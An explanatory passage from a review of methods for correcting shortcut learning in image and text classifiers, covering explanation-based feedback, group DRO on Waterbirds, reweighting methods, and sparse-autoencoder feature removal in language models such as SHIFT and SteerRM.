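Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, point out that many recent studies rely on simulated feedback of this kind, partly because studies with real users take so much work to organise. Simulated users don't get tired, and they know exactly where the fault is. Teso, Alkan and colleagues also found no research on how to ask people to mark pixels only when labels alone aren't enough, although marking takes far more effort than labelling.

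### From one wrong reason to another

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods that learn from marked images, again with simulated feedback. On the paper's version of Decoy MNIST, an ordinary network scored 78.9% on the test, and the six methods scored between 96.6% and 99.1%. On a similar set with pictures of clothing, one method didn't help. That method rewards the network for using the right pixels but doesn't stop it from also using the wrong ones.

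None of the methods improved accuracy on real images of skin lesions, some of which show coloured patches stuck to the skin. With Ross's penalty, the heat maps highlighted the patches less but started to highlight the dark corners of the images, which are probably spurious as well. Friedrich and colleagues see this as a benefit because it exposed a fault they hadn't known about. A user could mark the corners next, but the model might then rely on another spurious feature.

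A cleaner heat map can also mislead, because training can fit the particular explanation it penalises. After Ross's penalty was applied on Decoy MNIST, the gradients it uses showed no reliance on the grey square, but LIME still gave the square a score of 32%, down from 60%. Changing the square and rerunning the network is a better check, as with the hospital tag.

Friedrich and colleagues also gave each method arbitrary marks to test whether the feedback mattered. One method, CDEP, improved accuracy on Decoy MNIST by 17.8 points with arbitrary marks and 18.2 points with correct ones, so almost all of its benefit came from something other than the feedback. Enouen and Galhotra report no such test for CBDebug, though it would be easy to run one with randomly chosen concepts.

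### Ordinary accuracy

Repairing a model can make it worse on usual cases, where the spurious feature gives the right answer. In the students' sessions, CBDebug raised average accuracy in all four comparisons, for example from 92.3% to 93.7% for PIP-Net on Waterbirds. But half of the Waterbirds test images show a bird on an unusual background, so gains on the rare groups can raise the unweighted average even if accuracy on the common groups falls. Separate figures for the common groups would show whether that happened.

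Sagawa and colleagues avoid the problem by weighting each group by its share of the training images, so their figures are closer to what a user would see if birds appeared against their usual backgrounds.

### Repairs that use no explanation

The method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds is called group DRO, short for distributionally robust optimisation. It needs to know which group each training image belongs to, and it minimises the average error of the worst group:

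$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell(\theta;\,x_i,y_i).$$

Here $\ell$ is the error on one image and $n_g$ is the number of images in group $g$. A large network can memorise all the training images, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which leaves no error to reduce in any group. The method therefore works best when something prevents memorisation, such as a strong penalty on large weights or a short training time.

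| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on weights | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group DRO, short training | 93.2% | 86.0% |

The strong penalty raises the worst group's score by almost 25 points and lowers the average by less than one. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 89.9% for group DRO in the worst group. These results are well above CBDebug's 79.4%, but the comparison is rough because the networks differ.

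Group DRO requires a background label for every training image, whereas the students only had to review a list of concepts. Rough labels may be enough, though. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for whether the person wears lipstick and added four irrelevant labels, such as glasses. Group DRO then reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the correct labels and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

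Other methods need neither group labels nor explanations. Just Train Twice trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the images the first model got wrong. Learning from Failure trains a deliberately biased model alongside the real one and gives more weight to images that are hard for the biased model. Enouen and Galhotra tried both on PIP-Net. Just Train Twice made no real difference, but Learning from Failure reached 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, compared with 79.4% and 57.3% for CBDebug. CBDebug's results varied by three to four points between sessions, so its lead is uncertain on Waterbirds and negligible on MetaShift.

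CBDebug still lets an expert do things that these automatic methods don't, such as keep a "spurious" concept that the expert knows will remain reliable when the model is used.

A classifier's high worst-group accuracy may not last if the makeup of the rare group changes. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the rare group of Waterbirds. Most existing methods did noticeably worse, and worst-group accuracy for one of them, PDE, dropped by about 34.7%.

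### Removing features from language models

Researchers have tried the same kind of repair on text classifiers built on large language models. These models have no ready-made list of concepts, so a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, converts their internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In SHIFT, a method by Samuel Marks and colleagues, a person inspects these features and sets the spurious ones to zero.

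The usual test is Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short biographies labelled with profession and gender. If the training texts describe only male professors and female nurses, a classifier can learn to recognise gender instead of profession. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, scores a repair by

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{repaired}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{biased}}},$$

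where each $A$ is an accuracy and the ideal classifier learns from data without the bias. If the biased classifier scores 60%, the repaired one 80% and the ideal one 95%, the repair has closed 57% of the gap.

*SAEBench* replaces SHIFT's human judge with automatic feature selection, so its scores measure the autoencoder rather than a person's ability to spot a fault. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same test and selects the features that matter most to a small classifier trained to predict gender. This requires gender labels, and a developer who has them could also use group DRO.

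*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still relies on human judgement. The researchers ranked features by their influence on the predicted profession, selected by hand those related to gender, and set them to zero. Their method needed fewer features than SHIFT and much less computing time, particularly for large models.

*SteerRM* (2026) treats formatting as the spurious feature. Reward models, which score a language model's answers during training, may favour an answer for its layout. The researchers wrote pairs of answers that differed in format or style, found the features that responded to the difference, and suppressed them whenever the reward model was used, without retraining it. The pairs replace a human judge, but someone has to suspect formatting before writing them.

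*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) studies invariant risk minimisation, a method that doesn't use explanations but looks for a rule that works equally well in several sets of training data. For Bias in Bios, the researchers made two sets in which gender predicts profession to different degrees. In one set, 99% of the biographies describe someone of the more common gender for their profession. In the test data, gender points to the wrong profession. Nobody has to inspect features, but the researchers needed gender labels to create the two sets. A developer without such labels would have to find sources of data in which the spurious link already differs in strength.
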